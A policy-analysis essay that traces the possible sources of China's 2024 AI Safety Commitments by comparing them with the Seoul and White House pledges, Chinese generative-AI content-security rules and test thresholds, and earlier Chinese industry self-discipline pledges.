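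The last two rows are also evidence against simple copying from any of the three Western lists. All three include a promise on AI-generated content, but the 2024 Commitments do not. CAICT may have left it out because Chinese rules on deepfakes already required labels.

The order of topics is more suggestive. After an opening promise on organisation, the Chinese pledge covers red-teaming, the security of systems, vulnerabilities, capabilities and limits, research on risks, and society's challenges, and these six topics appear in the same order among Seoul's best practices. Information sharing is an exception, since it comes second in Seoul and near the end in the Chinese text. The shared order makes it somewhat more likely that the drafters had a list of this kind in front of them. Six topics arranged at random would match Seoul's order only once in 720 times, but that figure greatly overstates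 the evidence because some of the order is natural. Tests tend to come before the disclosure of what a model can do, and a lofty aim suits the end of a pledge. Two of the six topics also match only loosely.

The 2024 Commitments could have followed the White House commitments instead of the Seoul list. Both contain the same eight practices in the same order, because the Seoul list is largely a shortened version of the White House commitments. The Hiroshima code is a less likely model for the order, since it lists security controls after the reporting of capabilities.

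### The promise with no safety function

A promise to build AI that helps with great challenges does not make a model safer. Someone listing precautions from scratch would have little reason to include it, so it may have come from a foreign source. The wording is also similar to Seoul's, whose signatories will "develop and deploy" AI systems to "help address" challenges. The Chinese text of the 2025 revision uses verbs with the same meanings (开发和部署, 帮助应对).

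Suppose a drafter working from a Western list would include this promise 60% of the time, and a drafter without one would write something as similar 20% of the time. Finding the promise in the Chinese text would then triple the odds of borrowing, raising an even chance to 75%. The 20% is the figure most open to challenge, because the Chinese text ties the promise to "AI for good" (智能向善), a common phrase in Chinese writing on AI, and an industry alliance under a ministry might well want to mention benefits to society anyway. If the figure were 40%, the probability of borrowing would be only 60%.

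The wording of the promise about society's challenges matches the White House text at least as well as Seoul's. The Chinese and White House texts both refer to society's challenges, while the Seoul and Hiroshima texts refer to the world's. The White House and Chinese promises on research also both mention bias and discrimination, which Seoul's shorter version omits. These details are weak evidence, since "society" (社会) is an ordinary word in Chinese policy documents and bias is a standard worry about AI, but they make it hard to argue that the wording comes from Seoul in particular.

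### Singer's case for Seoul

Singer bases his textual argument on promises that the table also counts as matches, including red-teaming, disclosure, organisational structures and help with major challenges. In places he overstates how close the Chinese text is to Seoul's. He says both sets of companies will use red-teaming to identify severe threats and will be transparent towards governments, but the Chinese pledge doesn't mention severe threats or governments. It mentions only "all stakeholders" and the public. In the alliance's English version, the identical language he points to is mostly technical terms such as "red-teaming", "limitations" and "risk identification".

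Singer's point about officials restating foreign projects in the Party's vocabulary fits the preamble fairly well, which says safety supports "high-quality development". It doesn't fit most of the six promises, which are about encryption, access controls, penetration tests and emergency procedures. These measures come from computer security, and restating the Seoul Commitments in the Party's vocabulary would not have produced them. Singer himself notes that the Chinese pledge goes further than Seoul's on data and infrastructure.

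He attributes the missing red lines to economic policy. The Chinese government wants AI to boost growth and, after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, wants to show that it isn't overregulating them. A promise to halt development could look too restrictive.

This is plausible, but the drafters had no objection to halting as such. In its December report, CAICT advises companies to delay or cancel deployment if a high-priority risk would seriously affect a particular use and they can't mitigate it soon. It also advises them to compare the risk that remains after safeguards with a level they have decided to accept before judging whether a system is fit to deploy. This is close to Seoul's fourth paragraph, except that the advice covers deployment and not development, and CAICT wants companies to adjust the acceptable level as circumstances change. It regards eliminating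 all risk as neither possible nor worth pursuing. So Singer's explanation probably works better if it is narrowed to say that CAICT was willing to recommend stopping but not to have companies promise it in public.

Another possibility is that few people in China could have measured the relevant dangers. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the country had done little work on risks such as the spread of chemical and biological weapons before Shanghai AI Laboratory published its evaluations in July 2025. It would be odd for companies to promise to stop at a threshold that nobody nearby could test for. But Zhipu AI had already made that promise in Seoul. According to Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax and 01.AI, which also signed the Chinese pledge, joined the Seoul Commitments later. At least three of the seventeen companies were willing to commit to thresholds, but CAICT needed a text that the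 other fourteen, including state-owned telecom groups, would also sign.

The best reply to Singer is that CAICT and the companies didn't need the Seoul Commitments for most of this. CAICT and the alliance issued a risk management system for AI in December 2023, five months before the summit. In April 2024, a month before it, they launched a safety benchmark with more than 500,000 test inputs and over 80 templates for attacking a model through its prompts. The companies also had relevant experience, since ten of the seventeen contributed to China's national standard for the security of generative AI, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). On this view, the pledge shares with the Seoul Commitments what everyone in the industry already knew, lacks what was distinctive about them, and takes the rest from Chinese security practice.

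The reply is convincing about testing and security, but less so about the order of topics and the promise on society's challenges, which a benchmark or technical standard would be unlikely to supply. CAICT says in the foreword to the December report that it drew widely on international initiatives and the efforts of other economies, and also that its framework continues its own 2021 white paper. Some foreign influence on the pledge is therefore likely, but it is much harder to say whether that influence came from Seoul.

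The first Chinese promise matches the Seoul Commitments more closely than the White House commitments, because it covers roles, life-cycle management and a line drawn in advance, all of which are missing from the White House commitments. But the Hiroshima code also covers roles and life-cycle management, as does ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that CAICT describes in the same report. Only the line drawn in advance points specifically to Seoul. An early draft in which the drafters changed "threshold" (阈值) to "baseline" (基线) would be strong evidence for Singer's claim.

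## The 2024 Commitments compared with China's content-security rules

Five of the seventeen undertakings in the Chinese pledge have no counterpart in the Seoul Commitments, and others, such as penetration testing, match them only loosely. Most of these undertakings concern protecting data and computer systems, which Chinese law already required companies to do in 2024. The drafters could have taken them from the content-security rules for generative AI or from the broader laws on cybersecurity and data, but the broader laws fit the pledge much better.

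### Which services have to file

The regime is based on the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The CAC issued them jointly with six other national bodies, including MIIT. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. A laboratory that develops a model without releasing it is exempt, as is a factory that uses one internally.

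Article 4 begins with political requirements. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" (社会主义核心价值观) and must not generate prohibited content, such as material that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or spreads false information. Later clauses cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy, and the transparency and accuracy of the service.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define that phrase, but in practice it covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. Companies registered 238 of these in 2024, according to Concordia AI. Regulators can require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms, and they can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation.

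The procedure is lighter for companies that build on someone else's model. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a product that simply calls an already filed model needs only registration (登记), and its provider doesn't have to submit a safety assessment report. A company launching its own model has to go through the full filing (备案).

### What the assessment tests

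TC260 set the pass marks, which the Measures lack, in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a technical document released on 29 February 2024. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. The document lists 31 risks that apply to both the data that goes into a model and the content that comes out.

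| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values (8) | Inciting subversion; endangering national security or harming the state's image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence or obscenity; spreading false and harmful information; other content that the law prohibits |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
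| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; using a person's likeness without permission; harming reputation; harming honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other infringements |
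| Unsuitability for sensitive services such as medicine (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that doesn't help the user |

The first two groups get the most attention. A provider's library of filtering keywords should hold at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each risk to socialist core values and at least 100 for each form of discrimination. The other 14 risks require no keywords.

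The provider also writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, at least 500 that the model should refuse to answer, and at least 500 that it should answer. The last set includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid every sensitive topic.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | No number given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy information |
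| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| Model's answers, checked by hand, by keyword and by a classification model | 1,000 questions for each method | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

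TC260-003 also tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. TC260 published this almost three months before the Seoul summit, so Chinese standards writers didn't need the summit to write about such risks. But this passage is in chapter four, and the assessment covers only chapters five to eight, so a company can complete it without testing for any of these risks.

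### One chatbot's route to approval

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has trained a chatbot on 20 million documents. Its results are invented, but the steps follow the Guangzhou guide and the pass marks are TC260's.

The company notifies the provincial cyberspace administration, which gives it a filing form. The company's staff then run the assessment. They read 4,000 random training documents and find a listed risk in 120, so 97% are clean and the data pass. Software checks two million documents and flags 30,000, or 1.5%, which is also acceptable. In each of the three samples of 1,000 questions, at least 93% of the chatbot's answers are clean. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

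However, the model also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, which is over the limit of 15. Most of the 24 are about Chinese history. The engineers had made the model too cautious, so they retrain it until it refuses only nine, then repeat the other tests of its answers in case the retraining has changed them.

Three people sign the report: the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the overall assessment, and the manager responsible for its legal part. The company submits the report with the filing form, its service agreement and privacy policy, its rules for labelling data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. It also provides test accounts with and without the extra content filters, so that officials can see what the model produces without them.

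Provincial officials review the documents and test the chatbot themselves. If they reject the application, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again. Once they approve it, they forward it to the national CAC, which does its own review of the documents and the technology. If the application fails this review, the company must start a new filing. If it passes, the CAC issues a filing number and adds the chatbot to a public list.

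After the launch, the company has to monitor the chatbot's output and assess the model again after important updates. If a user enters illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the company has to act, for example by suspending that user's service.

A pass mark of 90% allows 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for biased or inaccurate remarks, but it would make no sense for instructions on producing a nerve agent, where even one correct answer is unacceptable. TC260's pass marks are probably the kind of "baseline" meant in the first Chinese promise. Any signatory that had filed a chatbot already had several such baselines and could have kept the promise by citing them.

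### What the national standard changed

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, later replaced TC260-003. China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The new standard keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark for a model's answers, but moves the list of risks and the detailed test methods into appendices labelled "for reference". Test questions must now cover every language and type of content that a service supports.

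Some of the additions bring the standard closer to the pledge on computer security. Providers must regularly inspect models for back doors, watch for data theft and adversarial attacks, and set up emergency measures for them. The standard also adds rules for models that run on a user's own device. It drops a clause on the supply of chips and the chapter that contained the warning about self-replication and weapons.

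The final standard came out four months after the pledge, so the pledge can't have drawn on it. Anyone who compares the pledge with the rules now in force will tend to overstate how much it took from domestic sources. The pledge's drafters could have read a May 2024 draft of the standard, but a clause in the final text is a possible source only if that draft already contained it.

The standard is more useful as evidence of what Chinese specialists mean by a baseline. Its introduction calls for standards that establish "safety baselines", and its body consists of rules on data, outputs and service. The English translation doesn't show which Chinese term the introduction uses, but if it is 基线, the term in the pledge, that would support reading the pledge's baselines as ordinary product standards.

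### Clauses with a source in Chinese law

The Cybersecurity Law, translated into English in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018), has applied to Chinese network operators since June 2017. A newer regulation, translated in AppInChina's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management*, specifies duties under that law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The government adopted it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The table compares these texts, the Interim Measures and TC260-003 with the pledge, using "close" and "loose" as in the comparison with Seoul.

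| 2024 Commitments | Nearest earlier Chinese text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. "Designate leader responsible for AI safety and security" | Cybersecurity Law, Article 21: "determine persons who are responsible for cybersecurity" | Close |
| III. Ensure the "accuracy and reliability of training data" | Interim Measures, Article 7: increase "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" | Close |
| III. Detect and address "data poisoning incidents" | TC260-003: reject sources with over 5% "illegal and unhealthy information" | Loose |
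| III. Encrypt data and "enforce access controls" | Network data regulation, Article 9: "encryption, backup, access control" | Close |
| IV. Conduct "security penetration tests" | TC260-003: conduct "regular security audits" | Loose |
| IV. "Identify and report security vulnerabilities" | Cybersecurity Law, Article 22: remedy flaws and "report to the competent departments" | Close |
| IV. Set up "emergency response procedures" | Cybersecurity Law, Article 25: "emergency response plans for cybersecurity incidents" | Close |
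| V. State a model's "applicable fields, and limitations" | TC260-003: disclose suitable uses and "limitations of the service" | Close |
| I. Take suitable measures for open-source releases | None | None |

Data poisoning is the least certain of the partial matches. TC260-003 protects training data by removing unlawful content, but poisoned data may look harmless, so sampling for the 31 risks could easily miss it. The network data regulation is a slightly closer match. According to *network data security management regulation*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, Article 19 requires providers of generative AI to strengthen the security of training data and to prevent and handle risks to it. That would cover poisoning, but the term probably came from the technical literature on attacks against AI, which Chinese and foreign specialists share.

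Encryption and access control have a much clearer precedent. Both are common in computer security, but less than three months before the pledge came out, the government adopted a regulation that names them together. CAICT almost certainly knew about it. Since the Seoul text has no equivalent, domestic law is the obvious explanation.

The Cybersecurity Law's chapter on network security does not mention penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points. The law requires yearly inspections, but only from operators of critical infrastructure. TC260-003 requires regular audits of code and development tools, which a company could carry out without penetration testing. The pledge therefore goes somewhat further than either text. Article 21 of the law refers to a national scheme of graded cybersecurity protection, whose technical standards may contain a closer match.

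The promise on emergencies closely follows Article 25. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260 also released a draft guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024, the same month as the pledge. The dates are too close to say that either influenced the other, and the law had already required emergency plans for seven years.

Domestic law also weakens some of the apparent matches with Seoul. The revised pledge calls the person in charge 安全负责人. The Cybersecurity Law uses the same phrase with "network" in front, 网络安全负责人. The term appears in Article 23 of the amended text in Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)* (2025), which was Article 21 before January 2026. Seoul's paragraph on roles, responsibilities and resources is vaguer, so if the drafters had a source for this promise, it was more likely the law.

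The promise to explain what a model can and can't do also has a Chinese precedent. TC260-003 requires providers to disclose a service's limitations on its homepage, in its service agreement or in other visible places, and the pledge likewise mentions service agreements as a place to tell the public about risks. The Seoul list of best practices mentions limitations and suitable uses, but not service agreements. At least two of the six close matches between the pledge and Seoul therefore have a Chinese source that fits about as well, which makes them much weaker evidence that the pledge borrowed from Seoul.

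The Chinese and White House promises on research both mention bias and discrimination. This overlap is also weaker evidence of Western influence, because the Interim Measures already required companies to prevent discrimination and TC260-003 listed nine forms of it.

Chinese law gives industry bodies a reason to write such a pledge. Article 11 of the Cybersecurity Law requires internet industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline and draw up norms of behaviour for their members, and Article 7 in the Chinese text of the network data regulation supports them in doing the same for data security. These provisions make a pledge less surprising, but they don't explain why the alliance issued one for AI safety seven months after Seoul.

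### What the content rules leave unexplained

The China AI Industry Alliance's English text of the pledge does not mention socialist core values, subversion, separatism, illegal information, filing, keywords or refusing questions. If CAICT had started from the content-security regime, the pledge would almost certainly mention that regime's central requirement. The pledge does tell companies to "prevent unauthorized outputs", but its stated purpose is to protect data security and privacy, so the concern is leaks rather than censorship.

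The second promise doesn't match the content-security rules well either. It calls for red-teaming and for evaluations of large models' "general understanding, reasoning, and decision-making capabilities". TC260-003 never mentions red-teaming. Its assessment mostly checks answers to a prepared bank of questions for forbidden or harmful content, whereas a red team changes its approach as it learns how the system reacts. A model could also reason badly about a medical case without producing any of the 29 kinds of illegal or unhealthy content in the first four groups.

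The closest match to the pledge in TC260-003 is the fifth group, which covers inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services. Medicine and finance appear in both documents, while education and law appear only in the pledge. Working with TC260-003 might well have given a drafter the idea of testing models by sector. But the pledge's emphasis on reasoning and decisions must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from the benchmarks that CAICT and the alliance were already running.

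Companies that helped draft TC260-003 could have carried some of its contents into the pledge. TC260 lists nine of the seventeen signatories, or companies in the same groups, among the drafting organisations: Baidu, Alibaba, MiniMax, SenseTime, iFlytek, Zhipu AI, Huawei, Ant Group and China Mobile. CAICT isn't on the list. If these companies commented on drafts of the pledge, they could have suggested wording from TC260-003. But if that happened on any scale, it's odd that the document's political content is completely absent from the pledge.

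### Whether the companies were restating existing duties

Chinese law already required much of what companies pledged in the third and fourth promises, including encrypting important data, controlling network access, fixing vulnerabilities and keeping an emergency plan. A company's conduct on these points after signing is therefore little evidence of the pledge's effect.

The pledge covers some activities that the Interim Measures do not. The Measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, while companies that sign the pledge promise to manage risk throughout development and deployment. The pledge also covers AI for industrial customers. For a firm that sells mainly to other businesses, the promises to test models and disclose their limits could be new duties, at least on paper. Red-teaming, penetration tests and the publication of research findings would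 also be new for many firms with public chatbots.

Where the two overlap, though, the legal rules are usually stricter. TC260-003 specifies sample sizes and pass marks, and a regulator can withhold approval. Signatories to the pledge promise only to test "rigorously". A signatory with a filed chatbot gave up little by repeating its legal duties in looser terms, which may help explain why CAICT could recruit seventeen rivals at once.

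### Why CAICT might leave out the CAC's main concern

Rivalry between ministries could explain the lack of a content pledge if CAICT was willing to help companies measure content risks but left it to the CAC to set their obligations. The CAC controls online content, so a CAICT pledge on the subject might have looked like interference, while cybersecurity and industrial AI were safer territory for an institute under MIIT. But neither MIIT nor CAICT avoided content altogether. MIIT had co-issued the Interim Measures, and CAICT's April 2024 benchmark covered content security, according to Concordia AI, alongside data security and the ethics of science and technology.

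CAICT may also have thought a promise on content unnecessary, or even awkward. Companies in China must obey political rules, and a voluntary promise to do so might suggest they had a choice. This can't be the whole explanation, because encryption and emergency planning were also compulsory and CAICT included both.

The range of signatories suggests a more practical reason. Rules on political speech matter a great deal to a public chatbot but hardly at all to software that inspects factory parts, whereas every signatory has data and computer systems to protect. However, CAICT added a sentence for large models, so it could also have added one on content for public services.

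Foreign influence would also explain the omission. If the drafters started from the Seoul or White House commitments, they had no political content to remove. If they wanted foreign readers to see the pledge as a contribution to AI safety, a promise to uphold socialist core values would have made that harder. But if they were localising a foreign text for Chinese institutions, they would have had good reason to add the country's best-known requirement for generative AI. The omission therefore fits a text written for foreign readers, or a narrow technical one, better than it fits a foreign idea adapted to the CAC's rules.

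Earlier pledges from the same alliance could help distinguish between these explanations, because CAICT wrote or organised some of them before there was a Seoul text to copy. If they also left out content control, the 2024 Commitments may have done so only because such pledges usually do.

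## Chinese industry self-discipline pledges before 2024

The AI Industry Alliance drafted a general pledge on AI in 2019, five years before the Seoul summit. Like the 2024 Commitments, it didn't include a promise to censor content, so the omission in the Commitments is weaker evidence of a foreign source or audience than it first appears. But some Chinese self-discipline pledges do address censorship, and the one that internet companies signed in 2002 was largely about it.

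### How a self-discipline pledge works

The Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) made the society itself responsible for carrying out the pledge. Human Rights Watch (2002), in a letter to Yahoo's chief executive, called the society "a government-affiliated organization".

The pledge took effect once representatives of a founding group had signed. The English version calls this the "first group", while the Chinese term (发起单位) means "initiating units". Other companies could join later or withdraw, and the society would publish updated lists.

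Signatories agreed to accept "supervision and criticism" from the public. Any signatory could report another to the society for breaking the pledge. If the society confirmed a breach that had done harm, it could notify the other members or expel the offender, but the pledge gave it no power to impose fines.

Under the pledge, signatories would also propose policies and legislation, and the society would pass their wishes on to the responsible government authority. Signatories could write narrower agreements for their own branches of the industry.

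Officials helped collect signatures. Tencent (2002) announced that Guangdong's communications administration and the provincial internet society had organised a signing on 29 June 2002, which Tencent and 20 other companies attended. Tencent later signed the 2024 Commitments.

### The internet pledge of 2002

Signatories promised not to publish or spread information that might endanger state security, disrupt social stability, or promote superstition or obscenity. Website operators agreed to monitor what users posted and avoid linking to harmful sites, and access providers agreed to block such sites, including foreign ones. The pledge also covered fair competition, intellectual property, the confidentiality of users' data, and protection against hacking and malicious code. The 2024 Commitments also address the last two subjects.

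AP's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact* reported more than 300 signatories since the pact's launch on 16 March 2002, including Yahoo's Chinese-language site. Yahoo's Beijing office confirmed that it had signed, according to Government Technology, an American trade magazine. It is less clear whether other foreign companies signed. The Los Angeles Times' *The Great Firewall of China* described Yahoo as "among the first foreign companies" to sign, which implies there were others, but the Washington Examiner's *The Yahoo! Kowtow* (2002) described it as probably the only one.

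Human Rights Watch warned that signatories had agreed to report offending websites to the Chinese authorities, but the revised text of July 2002 contains no such duty. The organisation may have had in mind binding rules from the same period, described in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002). Those rules required web publishers to report offending content to the state press administration, with penalties including heavy fines and closure of the site. In 2002, companies were therefore promising much of what the government was already ordering them to do, as many would do with data security in 2024, so the pledge wasn't a trial run for later regulation.

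Narrower pledges soon followed. In December 2003, the portals Sina, Sohu and Netease joined dozens of other online news outlets in pledging to submit voluntarily to government administration and public supervision, according to *China's Largest Internet Portals Enter Into Another "Self-Discipline" Arrangement* (2004) by the CECC, a US congressional commission on China. In September 2004, the three portals formed a similar alliance for wireless services.

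### The AI pledges of 2018 and 2019

Chinese industry figures were making public promises about AI safety by September 2018, when experts and academics backed the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development at the city's annual AI conference. *Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reported that the initiative called for risk assessment and oversight of critical processes such as "self-improvement and self-replication of machines". Because individuals made the statement, it had less institutional backing than an association's pledge. But it shows that worries about runaway AI had reached the Chinese industry more than five years before the Seoul summit.

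The alliance released its draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019 and invited comments until 30 June. It had more than 250 regular members at the time, according to New America. Its vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360, all of which signed the 2024 Commitments. New America couldn't tell whether every member would sign a final version. The draft is therefore good evidence of what the alliance was willing to ask for, but it doesn't show what any company promised.

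Under Article 5, companies would evaluate the safety and potential risks of their AI systems and keep the systems reliable throughout their life cycle. People would be able to supervise a system and take it over promptly, to avoid the effects of losing control of it. Other articles covered privacy, discrimination, ethical reviews, open-source sharing, insurance against harm from AI, and retraining for workers replaced by AI. Companies would also keep researching AI's potential risks and accept "society's supervision".

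By 2019, an alliance draft already covered life-cycle management, risk evaluation, data protection and research on risks. The 2024 Commitments are more specific. The earlier draft doesn't ask companies to appoint a safety leader, test a model before each release, or encrypt data.

Nothing in the 2019 draft can come from the 2024 Seoul commitments, but earlier foreign texts may have influenced it. Human dignity, fairness and explainability were already standard in Western lists of AI principles.

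### Did the alliance's work become regulation?

Singer argues that the alliance's involvement has tended to foreshadow regulation. He writes that in 2019 and 2020, working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and created a self-discipline pledge. He says the recommendations "formed the foundation" for China's rules on deepfakes and on recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of an app sees.

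*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024), a more detailed account by another Carnegie researcher, supports a weaker version of this claim. In early 2019 the CAC had the alliance set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) to study AI's role in online content. CAICT led it with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and leading platform companies attended its workshops.

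The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms, under which companies would protect users' data, respect their right to choose, and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements, and by 2020 the alliance offered a certificate for news recommendation systems based on these requirements. The committee collected examples of deepfakes and worked on ways to detect them, but Sheehan doesn't mention a pledge on deepfakes.

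The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect in March 2022. The rules gave users the right to turn off recommendations and delete the tags companies used to personalise them, and required companies to "actively transmit positive energy". These provisions resemble the committee's pledge, but the CAC had commissioned the committee's work and had already told platforms, in rules issued in December 2019, to promote positive content and respect users' choices. The pledge and the later rules could be alike simply because the same regulator was behind both.

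Other parts of the rules came from elsewhere:

- The protections for workers followed a magazine exposé in 2020 about delivery riders whose schedules were set by algorithms.
- The ban on using algorithms for unfair competition probably came from the market regulator.
- Tencent's research institute had promoted "deep synthesis", the term that replaced "deepfakes" in the rules on AI-generated media.
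- The algorithm registry may owe something to a Chinese legal scholar's proposal of 2016, or to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use.

Advisers who worked on the algorithm rules told Sheehan that the exposé had prompted the protections for workers. He reports no similar testimony about the pledge. His account of the committee relies on a slide deck that the alliance put online in 2020, which is good evidence of what the committee did but not of how much of its work the CAC used. He concludes that the committee let the CAC learn about the technology and try out possible rules, and that its work showed outsiders early on where regulation was heading.

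It is also unclear which pledge Singer means. The Chinese name he gives (行业自律公约) could equally refer to the general AI pledge of May 2019, which does not mention recommendation algorithms or deepfakes. Sheehan's evidence makes it likely that the alliance's work contributed to the regulations, but "formed the foundation" is too strong.

The episode also weakens one explanation for the lack of a content clause in 2024, that CAICT wanted to stay out of the CAC's remit. In 2019 CAICT led a committee within that remit at the CAC's request, and the committee's pledge included a promise about content. CAICT may have left the subject out in 2024 because the CAC hadn't asked for it this time.

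Shi Lin, the CAICT director who led the 2019 committee, also heads the Safety and Security Governance Committee that the alliance founded in September 2023. The newer committee would have been a natural place to draft the 2024 Commitments, though it isn't known to have done so. If it did, at least one person involved had years of experience with Chinese self-discipline pledges.

However, Chinese officials were exposed to foreign ideas as they developed domestic rules, so a pledge that grew out of those rules can also contain foreign ideas. Sheehan found that nearly every early article on deepfakes in China's state media cited American research, and an expert whom the CAC consulted on the algorithm rules pointed to the New York directory.

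### What the older pledges explain

The table compares the 2002 pledge and the 2019 draft with the China AI Industry Alliance's English text of the 2024 Commitments.

| Feature | 2002 internet pledge | 2019 draft AI pledge | 2024 Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 31 articles in four chapters | Preamble and 18 articles in four chapters | Preamble and six commitments |
| Opening | Policy for developing the internet | AI's power to transform industry and daily life | AI's benefits and risks |
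| Oversight | By the public | By society | By "all stakeholders" |
| Signatories | Founding group, with others free to join | None listed | Seventeen "first companies" |
| Promise to obey state law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Promise to prevent harmful content | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for a breach | Notice to members or expulsion | None | None |
| Testing | None | Evaluate safety and potential risks | Red-team models before release or update |
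| Transparency about AI | None | Make a system's decisions explainable | State a model's capabilities, uses and limitations |
| Research on AI's risks | None | Yes | Yes, including agents and robots |

The tone of the preamble, the call for oversight and the list of first signatories all fit the Chinese tradition. The 2019 and 2024 documents both open with AI's importance to society, then present the companies' promises in the first person ("we"). The call for oversight is the most consistent feature, appearing in all three documents.

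The layout fits less well, because the older pledges look like statutes, with numbered articles and a clause on who may interpret them, while the 2024 Commitments are a short list of promises, much like the Seoul and White House texts. The names differ too. The 2002 pledge and the 2019 draft are each called a 公约 (a joint or public pledge), but the 2024 document is called 承诺 (commitments). A drafter who wanted a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul Commitments would naturally choose 承诺, but it is also the everyday Chinese word for a promise, so it adds only a little to the case for borrowing.

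The lack of a promise to obey the law is more surprising, because both older texts included one and it would have been easy to repeat. CAICT may have thought the promise would mean little to foreign readers, or may have dropped it with the other formal clauses when it shortened the format.

Red-teaming has no precedent in the older pledges, but CAICT was interested in it before the Seoul summit. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that in March 2024, two months before the summit, CAICT and Concordia AI asked for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risks, including red-teaming. CAICT therefore didn't have to learn about red-teaming from the Seoul text, though it could have learned about it from the White House commitments.

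The promise on model transparency is new to the pledges, though TC260 already required something similar of chatbots. The 2019 draft covered explaining how an AI system reaches a decision, but not telling people what a model can and can't do.

The pledge on frontier research in the 2024 Commitments had some precedent in earlier Chinese documents. The Shanghai Initiative raised the issue of self-improving machines in 2018, the alliance's 2019 draft included research on risks, and a CAICT paper of November 2023 discussed humans losing control of AI. The 2024 Commitments add agents and robots, but a drafter could have got those from following the technology, without reading anyone else's pledge.

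### State sponsorship in China and the West

Western governments also sponsor voluntary pledges, so a pledge organised by a ministry's research institute need not be Chinese in origin. The British and South Korean governments "secured" the Seoul Commitments from the sixteen companies, as Computer Weekly put it, and the White House had gathered promises from American developers in 2023.

In another example, from September 2024, three months before the Chinese pledge, the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the "first signatories" of voluntary pledges to start applying the principles of the EU's AI Act before its rules took effect. Like Chinese self-discipline pledges, the pact had an official sponsor, an initial group of companies and a close link to regulation, so these features are not unique to China.

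State sponsorship therefore doesn't prove that the 2024 Commitments had Chinese roots. It also doesn't prove that CAICT copied the idea of a joint pledge from Seoul, because Chinese associations had been organising such pledges since 2002.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments put their own names to the Seoul text, whereas MIIT worked through an institute and an industry alliance. Companies also have a continuing relationship with CAICT and the alliance, which evaluate and certify their products. Sheehan says the certificates give companies a sense of where regulation is going and help them sell to government buyers. A company might sign a CAICT pledge partly to stay on good terms with the institute, even without pressure. But Moonshot AI, a prominent developer, isn't among the signatories, so either it was able to decline or CAICT didn't recruit every prominent developer.

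The older pledges don't explain why the alliance, which had a draft AI pledge in 2019, didn't release the safety commitments until December 2024. By then the Seoul summit had taken place, but the Communist Party's leadership had also called for oversight of AI safety in its July 2024 decision.

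## Party and state directives set against the dates of the pledges

In July 2024, five months before the alliance released its pledge, the Third Plenum of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Party decisions like this one set ministries' priorities for years afterwards. The Plenum could therefore explain the timing of the 2024 Commitments, but so could the Seoul summit in May 2024.

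The Plenum's decision doesn't call for a pledge, and "supervision" (监管) normally means regulators and rules, not voluntary promises. CAICT may have wanted to show the leadership that the industry ministry was responding, but there is no direct evidence of this. CAICT published a report on AI risk in the same month as the pledge, and the first official text cited in its foreword is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, not the more recent Plenum decision.

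### What came before what

Zhang and colleagues describe the main directives of 2025, and *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, covers several later ones. The table shows where they fall by date relative to the two pledges.

| Date | Text | What it asks for | Does it bind companies? | Came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | A system for supervising AI safety | No, it directs officials | Both pledges |
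| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Countermeasures for a list of AI risks | No | Both pledges |
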